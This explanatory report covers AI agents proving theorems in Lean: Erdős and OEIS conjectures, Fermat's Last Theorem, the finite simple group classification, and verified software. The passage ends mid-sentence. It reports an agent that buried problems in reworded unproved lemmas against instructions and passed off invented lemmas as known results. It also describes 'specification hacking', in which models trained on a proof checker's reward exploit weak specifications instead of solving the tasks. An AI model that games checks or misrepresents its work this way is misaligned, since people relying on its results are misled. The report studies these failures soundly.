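The group tested step-by-step and whole-proof systems, including ReProver, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2. Success dropped sharply on the longer pieces. Long reasoning before the proof, which had helped a lot on miniF2F, did not improve the results and often wasted tokens. These provers were trained for competitions, so the results may differ for the general-purpose agents of late 2026.

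StochBench, a newer set of 450 graduate-level statements about random processes, gives some idea of where such agents still fail. Eureka proved 111 (97%) of the 114 statements that use existing or shared definitions. The other 336 concern objects that Mathlib doesn't define, so the statements list the objects' properties as assumptions. Eureka proved 72% of these. Missing definitions seem to be a bigger obstacle here than the difficulty of the subject.

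### 353 open Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,200 problems by Paul Erdős and his collaborators on a website. Volunteers have stated some of them in Lean for Formal Conjectures, an open collection of unsolved problems that Google DeepMind maintains. The collection's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), presents it as a benchmark that changes as people add and solve problems.

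In February 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues used a more elaborate version of a basic agent to try to settle all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection.

The basic agent runs independent copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a Lean file containing the theorem and a `sorry`. Lean compiles the file after each of the model's edits and returns any errors. At the end of a session, the model adds its findings to the file as comments, and the next session starts with only this file. The agent stops when one copy has a complete proof. Since an open conjecture could be false, the model may also change a marked word in the statement from "true" to "false" and prove the negation.

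The stronger agent runs ten copies that share their unfinished proofs. Choosing which draft to continue is difficult, because Lean only reports whether a file compiles and which gaps remain. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven drafts at a time, and the program converts the rankings into chess-style ratings. New sessions mostly start from highly rated drafts, but the program also favours drafts it has rarely tried. The copies also share the results of sending gaps to AlphaProof, so that they don't attempt the same gap again.

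The stronger agent settled nine of the 353 statements at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine are parts of problem 12, which Erdős and András Sárközy posed in 1970. The first part asks for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones, but which still has at least about √N members up to N. The agent built the set from blocks of numbers that lie far apart:

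1. Each block has its own odd prime. The prime divides every number in that block, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by it.
2. Suppose a divides b + c, where b and c are larger and at least one of them is in a later block. Then the prime for a's block also divides b + c. But b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2, so this is impossible.
3. Suppose all three are in the same block. The largest number in a block is at most 1.1 times the smallest, so b + c could only be 2a. This is also impossible, since b and c are both larger than a.

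The blocks hold enough numbers to keep the count above the required level even just before the next block starts. In the published write-up, the agent also ensures that no block contains three equally spaced numbers, and uses this to rule out b + c = 2a. As step 3 shows, this precaution was unnecessary. After the team shared the proofs, someone pointed out that a small change to the construction in the 1970 paper would have answered both parts.

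Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count seven different problems among the nine statements, of which four were clearly resolved. Problem 12 has a third part that is still open, and for problem 138 the agent proved only a variant.

In its failed attempts, the agent often put the entire difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that was a slightly reworded version of the theorem, even when instructed not to. In other drafts, it left lemmas unproved and presented them as known results, but the team found that it had invented them. Lean kept these drafts from counting as proofs.

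The cost of a few hundred dollars excludes attempts on the 344 statements on which the agent failed. The stronger agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic one on two of the hardest problems it solved, but the basic agent was cheaper on most of the others.

### How misstated problems came to light

Some of the agent's proofs were correct but answered the wrong question. Problems 125 and 741 concern the density of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. More precisely, it is the value that the share up to N approaches as N grows. If the share keeps fluctuating without approaching a single value, the set has no density in the strict sense, but it still has upper and lower densities, the highest and lowest levels to which the share keeps returning.

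The Lean statements used the strict sense of density. After the agent solved them, the team had the statements changed to lower density for problem 125 and upper density for the first part of problem 741, and the agent solved these too. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent disproved the problem 741 statement for strict density but proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density remains open.

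The team also applied the agent to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists number sequences and conjectures about them. From 2,649 conjectures, Gemini chose 500 that looked interesting but not famous, and translated them into Lean. Eight were dropped for technical reasons, leaving 492. To guard against bad translations, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gives the sequence's first few terms, such as 1, 4, 9 for the square numbers. This catches a wrong definition of the sequence but not a mistake in the conjecture about it, so people also reviewed the results. They accepted 44 of the 492 as correctly stated and newly proved.

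### Later results on the same problems

Three months later, general-purpose models in a simple loop did much better on the OEIS conjectures. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave each model Lean, a text editor and a command line, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492, or 30%. The average cost of a success was about $10, similar to Google DeepMind's estimate for its own agent. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of 100 conjectures chosen at random. Giving the models a library of 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference, and neither did using a more elaborate agent.

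The gap between 44 and 147 overstates the progress. Nobody reviewed the 147 statements for translation errors, and mistranslated statements tend to be easier to settle. When Adamczewski rechecked the results with Comparator, five conjectures had an unusual defect, and the count fell to 144. Probably few mathematicians have worked on these conjectures. One person, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and almost half concern sequences whose entries list no references.

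*h1* (2026) describes a new prover tested on six of the nine Erdős statements. The prover solved five, and all its attempts at the sixth, problem 125, ended because Lean timed out.

Adamczewski and Bloom made a harder test from 68 open conjectures. Bloom picked them, and each would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. The list includes the main question of problem 138, which is still open.

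With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000. One of these, which Erdős had worked on since 1931, was the first problem on Bloom's website. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which different subsets have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

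### Open problems and competition problems

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but an "open" label may only mean that the website's editor doesn't know of a solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions Erdős problem 397, which AI appeared to have solved until people noticed that it had been a question in China's 2012 Olympiad team selection. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary language, went through 700 problems labeled "open" and produced 13 results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a success rate, because some of the 13 were solutions Aletheia had found in the literature.

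The intended meaning of a problem can also be unclear. In January 2026, problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognized as solved by AI alone, with no earlier solution known. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the argument, and Aristotle wrote the Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the first proof settled one version of the problem, but that it wasn't clear whether this was the intended one.

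Competition problems don't have these difficulties. Their wording is settled, they all have solutions, and contestants' results show how hard they are, so a system's failure on one is informative. If a system fails on an open problem, the problem may be too hard for anyone, or impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. Researchers can also give the same competition problems to every new model, while a solved conjecture soon enters the training data of later models.

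Open problems vary so much in difficulty that a success rate depends mostly on who chose the problems. The agents resolved 3% of the Erdős statements that volunteers had formalized, and Astra resolved 3% of Bloom's selection, but Astra's result is far more impressive. Bloom had earlier criticized the use of his website as a benchmark because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods.

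Requiring a Lean proof also makes an open problem harder, even for a model that has found the idea, because the argument may rely on published theorems that Mathlib lacks and the model then has to prove those first. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may therefore substantially understate the models' mathematical ability. Competition problems rarely need such theorems, so PutnamBench barely tests whether a system can build up a theory before using it.

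## Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups: many agents formalizing long proofs

Most of the work in formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem is building theory that Mathlib lacks, a skill that competition problems hardly test. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which took Wiles a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. The published proof is 129 pages long and relies on decades of earlier research.

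Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The project has five years of funding, in which Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that a team of Claude agents had written in 11 days in August.

### The argument in outline

It is enough to prove the theorem for exponent 4, which Fermat did himself, and for odd prime exponents p. Wiles's argument assumes that a solution exists for some p and derives a contradiction:

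```
a solution of  aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ
   ↓    Frey's construction
the elliptic curve  y² = x (x − aᵖ) (x + bᵖ)
   ↓    Wiles, starting from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell
a cusp form that matches the curve
   ↓    Ribet, with the help of a theorem of Mazur
a cusp form of weight 2 and level 2
   ↓    no such form exists
contradiction
```

Cusp forms are functions with an unusually large number of symmetries, and the level is a whole number that specifies which symmetries a form has. Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified 1995 account of the proof, and proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs. According to Buzzard, the argument covers primes from 17 upwards. An earlier human formalization covers the smaller odd primes, because it proves the theorem for all "regular" primes and the first irregular prime is 37.

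### Why the first attempts failed

A long proof can be divided among many agents by writing an outline with a `sorry` at every gap and having the agents fill the gaps in the same set of files. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this breaks down. When one file changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if the change affects only a proof. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with each other. Some large projects avoid this by merging changes one at a time, but then the agents spend their time waiting in a queue.

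Anthropic's first attempts failed mainly because of poor coordination. The agents had some early success but lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that the agents forgot which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. These attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated lines.

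The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, an open platform for formalizing mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who set out to test Claude on the theorem, had designed the platform with collaborators at Columbia.

### Separating statements from proofs

Prove2Me stores each theorem as a card with a formal statement, which ends in `sorry`, and a description in ordinary language. A proof goes in a separate file and must prove exactly the statement on the card, without `sorry` or new axioms. An agent can also submit a disproof. Nobody can edit a statement after it is published.

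A proof may import other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch and illustrate it with Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture. The theorem concerns strings of n bits, where two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. Any set of more than half the strings must include one with at least √n neighbours in the set. For n = 4, there are 16 strings, and the argument for a set of nine is short:

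1. Huang's matrix has a row and a column for every string, with 1 or −1 where two strings are neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Half of its 16 eigenvalues are 2, and the other half are −2.
2. Keep only the rows and columns of the nine chosen strings. By a theorem of Cauchy, the largest eigenvalue of this smaller matrix is at least as large as the eighth largest of the full one, which is 2.
3. Some chosen string has at least as many chosen neighbours as this eigenvalue, so it has at least two.

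On Prove2Me, each step of a proof is a separate card, and a proof-sketch derives the theorem from the cards. Agents can prove the cards in any order without loading the main theorem, and the platform marks the theorem as proved when the last card is done. One agent wrote a sketch that relied on a false lemma. Another agent disproved the lemma, and the first posted a corrected version with the missing boundary condition.

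Anthropic says the platform helped with the Fermat proof in three ways:

- **A graph of statements.** The graph records which theorems are still open and what depends on them. An agent that has lost track of the project can use it to choose its next task.
- **Separate files for statements and proofs.** A proof imports only the statements it uses, so Lean doesn't have to recompile it when someone changes how one of them is proved.
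- **Descriptions in ordinary language.** Agents can search these for an existing theorem before they write a new one.

The design also reduces how much people have to read. Lean checks that the main theorem follows from the intermediate ones, so a badly chosen intermediate statement can waste effort but can't make the final result wrong. On Prove2Me, a person therefore has to approve only the goal, the definitions it uses and a few milestones. For people who don't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original source translates each of these statements back into ordinary mathematics for comparison.

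Anthropic did not report a run with the same model on another platform, so it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to Prove2Me. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own projects, where newer models could also explain the results.

### Eleven days in August

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, which began on August 7:

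| Day | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | existence of the special primes used in the Taylor–Wiles argument |
| 2 | one case of Mazur's theorem; about 2,100 theorems in total |
| 5 | the part of Mazur's work that the proof needs |
| 6 | more than 10,000 theorems in total |
| 8 | the central step of Ribet's argument |
| 11, 11:05 am | a special case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, the starting point of Wiles's argument |
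| 11, 10:00 pm | the last open statement, which completed Ribet's theorem, Wiles's argument and Fermat's Last Theorem |

The agents were poor at estimating how long things would take. On the morning of day 5, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. On day 10, a step that one agent had estimated at weeks took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part in another form. They also underestimated. On day 4, Claude noticed that a lemma estimated at a few days depended on Ribet's theorem, which the plan estimated would take months.

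Before working on a statement, agents usually had other agents check that it was true. Lean would reject any proof of a false statement, but agents could waste days looking for one, and every sketch that used the statement would be worthless. The reviewers recalculated formulas, tried special cases and compared statements with what they remembered of the literature. On day 2, for example, Claude checked by hand that the point (5, 9) lies on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15, where both sides equal 90.

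On the last evening, about an hour and a half before the end, a reviewing agent discovered, when another agent objected, that it had approved a false lemma. The lemma was roughly that two maps F and G are equal if they give the same result after multiplication by r. This doesn't follow, because multiplication by r can send different points to the same place. On a clock face, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The reviewer had used a rule that is valid only when the multiplication comes before the maps. It decided to post a correction.

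That morning, one agent had reviewed another false lemma and passed it, arguing that a certain case was fine. A second agent then calculated that case and found a counterexample. The agents could also correct a false statement quickly. On day 9, they found one at 10:10 am, and by 12:54 pm they had proved the whole branch of the argument that contained it.

Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and Anthropic did not verify the mathematics in them. The excerpts are good evidence that the agents caught some of their errors, but Anthropic does not say how many false statements the reviewers missed or how much time the agents lost on them.

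### Checking the finished proof

When prove2me marked the theorem as proved, Lean had checked each card separately, against only the statements that card imports. These checks would not catch a circular argument, in which two theorems rely on each other, so a Claude agent told the team to describe the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later, they built everything as a single Lean project, with no `sorry` and only Lean's three standard axioms. The project also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator and the independent checker nanoda accepted the result.

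The proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Besides the 29,511 theorems, it contains about 533,000 smaller lemmas. The agents generated about six billion output tokens with an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. That is about 460 tokens per line, far more than a typical line of Lean contains, so most of the output must have been reasoning, messages and discarded attempts.

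People wrote the one-line statement of the goal but no other Lean and no mathematics during the run. They sometimes set priorities, as when Peng wrote "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents built on a lot of earlier human work. They used Mathlib throughout, took the opening of the argument from the plan for Buzzard's project, and adapted 106 files from that project and from the formalization for regular primes, including some of the machinery for Wiles's central argument. Most importantly, mathematicians had already published the proof and spent three decades explaining it.

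### What Buzzard made of it

In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, Buzzard reports that he compiled the proof, ran Comparator on it and found that it checks out. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean was also slow at moving between files on a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, so Buzzard found it easier to explore the proof through web pages that Anthropic supplied.

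Buzzard thinks mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem itself from the work. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he can tell, the formalization faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it. He is excited because, if agents can work through thousands of pages in 11 days, they could check new papers as people write them and find gaps in older ones. He has doubts about parts of the Langlands program, a large area of modern number theory, and expects machines to settle whether those doubts are justified.

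Buzzard's own project will continue. Anthropic's proof goes further than he had promised, because it does not assume the results of the 1980s. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document that helps people explore the modern proof. Claude formalized the older proof from the 1990s, and Buzzard doubts that Anthropic will write such a document.

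### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as every whole number breaks down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. They are the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups, 16 families known as groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

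Formalizing just one part of the classification of finite simple groups used to be a major project. In 2012, after six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a Coq proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, which says that every simple group of odd size is cyclic. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) lists several later projects, including a Lean development that covers this theorem and one other major step. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the whole classification, completed in 24 days.

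| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | about 13 million | about 43.1 million |
| Agents | dozens | dozens |
| Human part | goal statement and occasional priorities | initial plan, direction by engineers and mathematicians |
| Problems in published arguments | none reported | many minor errors and 34 noteworthy deviations |

People were much more involved in formalizing the classification than in formalizing the Fermat proof. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents and consulted several of the group theorists whose work the classification rests on. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and publish the plan they gave the agents at the start.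 Neither project is therefore a clean test of what agents can do alone, and Axiom's is weaker evidence than Anthropic's.

### The flaw in the Unbalanced Group Theorem

Most of the errors Axiom found in the literature were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in proving that the list of simple groups is complete.

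In 1954, Richard Brauer emphasized a strategy for identifying simple groups from their involutions, which are elements that undo themselves when applied twice. The idea is to study the centralizer of an involution t, which consists of all elements that commute with t. A centralizer can have a complication that the whole group lacks, namely a normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A normal subgroup is one that can be used to break a group into smaller pieces.) If O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements, then G is unbalanced when, for some involution t,

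```
O( centralizer of t )  is not contained in  O(G)
```

For example, the alternating group on seven cards consists of all the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Let t swap card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. The rotations of cards 5, 6 and 7 commute with t and form a three-element normal subgroup of the centralizer of t. The whole group is simple, so it has no normal subgroup of that size and is therefore unbalanced. The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies all such groups.

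*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's published proof, from 1986, depends. The theorem is true. Axiom proved it in a different way, which it describes in a separate paper, and Lean has checked the new proof along with the rest of the classification.

This makes the formalized classification more informative for mathematicians than the formalized Fermat proof. It confirms a result they already believed, but also replaces a faulty argument that had been in the literature for 40 years. The reason may be that people had read Wiles's original proof more closely. Several mathematicians checked it line by line before publication and many others have taught it since, while few people can have read all 15,000 pages of the classification.

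### Maintaining millions of lines

About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with the Imperial College project and explain what might keep it out of Mathlib. Claude answered that the proof is unreadable as mathematics, partly because the team removed the agents' comments before publication. Over 900 files are longer than Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, which only two of Mathlib's own files exceed. The special cases are also a problem, because Mathlib is meant to contain general theorems that later work can use. The documentation for Claude's proof includes a warning against citing its version of Ribet's theorem, for example, as a formalization of the general result.

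The proof files also contain a lot of duplication. About two in five of their theorem statements repeat a statement from another file word for word, and about a fifth of all their lines are copies. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This duplication is a side effect of the design that let the agents work in parallel. Agents could search and import the cards, but each card also has an average of 18 small lemmas that exist only in its proof file, so an agent that needed one of these elsewhere had to copy it or write it again.

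The proof also takes a lot of work to update. Tactics such as `simp` automatically use lemmas from the library, so adding a lemma to Mathlib can change what a tactic does and break an old proof. To prevent this, the platform starts each file with a generated section that switches off many of these automatic features. These sections make up 31% of the project's size. Even so, moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the 29,511 proof files, and 19% of them needed individual repairs. A complete build takes almost six hours on 96 cores with 512 gigabytes of memory. Agents can do the repairs, but running them costs money with every upgrade.

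Mathlib's maintainers avoid such problems by breaking arguments into small, general lemmas. Testa (2026) described short proofs as a sign of good code in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, a March lecture on the classification. Translating a paper proof directly tends to produce what Testa calls "walls of haves", after the Lean keyword `have`, which introduces an intermediate claim. Such a proof is valid, but other proofs can't cite the claims inside it. Testa considered choosing good lemmas more an art than something to automate.

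Claude suggested that people adding the missing theory to Mathlib could still use its files as a reference without copying them. That would take time, since Mathlib already has more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting for review and requires contributors to understand any code an AI wrote for them.

Machines can write Lean libraries as well as isolated proofs. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The formal version has about 16 million lines, and Axiom designed it as a single library whose definitions and theorems other projects can import. Each Lean declaration has a permanent link to the corresponding passage in the original. How reusable the library is will depend on how well it keeps working with new versions of Lean and whether other people build on it.

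### What it costs

Buzzard received £1 million for five years and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more in 11 days. Anthropic reports the number of output tokens but not the cost, and the count excludes everything the agents read.

Smaller projects can be cheap. Chen and colleagues list several that volunteers completed on Prove2Me in the summer of 2026, along with an earlier project by Fabian Gloeckle and others that used a large swarm of agents:

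| Project | Lines | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook on algebraic combinatorics (the earlier swarm) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |
| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| Paper on matrix completion | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| Textbook on linear optimization | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

The costs are not comparable. The swarm's $100,000 is an estimate of what its model use would cost at metered prices. The other figures are the price of one month's subscription, about $200 per participant. The computing power behind a heavily used subscription may cost far more. The volunteers also had newer models, and the projects differed in difficulty.

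The table does give an idea of what a small group can now afford. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days.

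## Proofs about software: what a verified program guarantees

For the Fermat proof, people wrote a single line of Lean, stating a theorem whose meaning mathematicians had agreed on for centuries. Theorems about programs rarely have such a ready-made statement, so someone has to write a specification, a formal description of what the program should do. The proof shows only that the program meets this specification. A language model can now write the specification, the program and the proof, so a mistake in the specification can easily go unnoticed.

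Take a function that should sort lists of natural numbers. An obvious specification is that the output is in order:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no element is larger than a later one. This function ignores its input and always returns the empty list. An empty list has no elements out of order, so Lean accepts the proof.

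Requiring the output to have the same length as the input doesn't help much, because the function could return a list of zeros. Even requiring the same length and the same values leaves a gap, since a function could turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2, 2]. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, with every value occurring equally often in both. Lean's name for this is `Perm`:

```
(sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)  ∧  (sort xs).Perm xs
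```

For each input, exactly one list satisfies both conditions, so the specification now determines the output. It still doesn't limit the running time. A program that tries rearrangements one at a time until one is in order also meets the specification, although a list of 20 numbers can have more than 10¹⁸ rearrangements.

With dependent types, a programmer can put the specification into the type of the function:

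```
(xs : List Nat) → { ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs }
```

A function of this type returns a list together with a proof that the list is the sorted version of the input. A version that always returns the empty list would not type-check.

### Testing code, specifications and proofs separately

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, introduced a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean that tests the three skills one at a time. Each specification has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. One task is to remove the element at position k from an array s, counting positions from zero:

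```
precondition     k < s.size
postcondition    the result is one element shorter than s
                 the elements before position k are unchanged
                 the later elements have moved one place to the left
```

The tests include wrong outputs as well as right ones. Removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong outputs [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4] each violate a different line of the postcondition, so each can expose a specification that omits that line.

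To grade a specification that a model wrote, Ye and colleagues compare it with a reference version. If P and Q are the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ are the model's, then for inputs x and outputs y the definitions are:

```
sound precondition        P(x)               →  P′(x)
complete precondition     P′(x)              →  P(x)
sound postcondition       P(x) and Q′(x, y)  →  Q(x, y)
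complete postcondition    P(x) and Q(x, y)   →  Q′(x, y)
```

A sound specification rejects every wrong program, and a complete one accepts every right program. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" is complete but not sound. In the task of removing the element at position k from an array s, the precondition k < s.size − 1 is unsound because it accepts a program that fails on the last element. The precondition k < s.size + 1 is incomplete because it requires a program to remove the element at position 5 from an array whose last position is 4. The grading program first tries to prove that a specification is sound and complete and falls back on tests if it can't, so some specifications count as correct without a proof.

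With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and sound and complete specifications for 52.3%, but proved only 4.9% of the theorems. When a model had to write everything from the description, the best score was 3.2%. In that test, the proof had to show that the model's code met the reference specification. Otherwise a model could have written a specification that repeated its code, making the proof trivial.

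Goedel-Prover-V2, trained on mathematics, proved 11.2% in one attempt, and the best result with 64 rounds of revision was 20.1%. *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, solved roughly 11% with up to 16 rounds. Opus 4.5 was probably still behind the specialised provers. The post says it matched provers that had 64 rounds, but Ye and colleagues' 11.2% is for a single attempt.

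CLEVER, which Thakur and colleagues released in 2025, has 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises. It tests whether a model can write a specification, and whether it can write code for a given specification and prove the code correct. It does not separately test whether a model can prove existing code correct, the task models did worst on in VERINA.

### Specification hacking

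A model can hardly cheat the proof checker when the theorem is fixed, but if it also writes the program, it can look for one that is easy to prove correct. Tan ran into this problem while training open models to write verified programs in Dafny. In Dafny, which is not a dependently typed proof assistant, programmers attach specifications to their code and an automatic solver searches for most of the proof.

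Tan used GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek's provers, and rewarded every program that Dafny accepted. On tasks adapted from a collection of coding problems, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems, which Tan calls specification hacking.

GRPO quickly reinforces programs that exploit a weak specification. Suppose the specification for sorting requires only that the output is in order. In a group of eight attempts, one returns the empty list and passes, while the other seven are real sorting programs that fail because of errors in their proofs. Training then strongly favours returning the empty list and moves the model away from sorting.

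Tan then removed tasks with vulnerable or incomplete specifications and let the models revise their programs after seeing Dafny's errors. On the cleaned tasks, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result was cheating. Still, it shows that a rising reward can be a poor measure of progress when nobody has checked the specifications.

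The thesis also tests a Lean system that needs no extra training. It splits a proof into smaller goals, reads Lean's error messages and repairs failed parts. On a pilot set, this raised the success rate from 46.2% with simple repair to 69.2%. Those percentages would fit six and nine problems solved out of 13, so the gain may be only three problems. On VERINA, the system solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. If those 42 were the only ones left, the total would be 154 of 189, or 81%, far above the scores from 2025. Tan also built Dalek-Bench from a project to verify a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. Early results there were weak, which suggests that success on short exercises does not yet carry over to a large codebase.

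### A bug underneath a correct proof

Even a good specification covers only part of the software that people run. lean-zip is a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct on their own. One of its main theorems, slightly simplified, is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
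```

lean-zip includes a proof that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. On its own, this is a weak specification, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only data produced by `compress`, while an attacker can send the decompressor anything. lean-zip has other proofs about the details of the compression format.

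The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which Claude searched lean-zip for bugs. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Claude used fuzzers, which run software on many altered inputs to detect crashes. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

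The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The computer's arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, and a ZIP file can declare any size it likes, including 2⁶⁴ − 1:

```
24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1)   =   2⁶⁴ + 23   →   23
```

The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and reads the file into them with a limit of 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the data can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which was in every version of Lean 4 at the time. The second bug was in lean-zip's own code for opening archives, which no theorem covered. The code tried to reserve as much memory as the file declared, without checking this against the file's actual size, and crashed.

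The episode can be read as a warning about the word "verified". According to the post, Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, had presented lean-zip as correct from end to end. But anyone who installs it also gets the runtime and the archive code, and a tiny file can crash the program.

On the other reading, verification worked, because every theorem about lean-zip is still true and neither bug was in the code that the theorems cover. Some readers objected that the title suggests an error in the proof. The author also considers the lack of bugs in the verified code the more remarkable result. Similarly, in 2011 testers of CompCert, the verified C compiler, found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

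The second reading is a fairer assessment of the proofs, but the fuzzing is weaker evidence for them than it looks. Lean normally prevents memory errors even in programs without theorems, so the absence of such errors may have little to do with the proofs. The fuzzing also tested mainly for crashes, not for wrong output.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Proving theorems about the compiled program avoids having to trust the compiler and runtime. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

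The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each library there already has one or more harnesses, short programs that feed it test data. The team used these as specifications, so nobody had to write new ones for 123 libraries. A harness for a compression library could look like this:

```
test(data):
    packed   = compress(data)
    restored = decompress(packed)
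    assert restored == data
```

A fuzzer runs the harness on as many inputs as it can, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes. The proof covers all inputs up to a fixed size. *Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the project OSS-Verify, describes the property that Claude had to prove:

```
for every input under 64 MB,
every response of the modelled operating system,
and every memory layout in the model:
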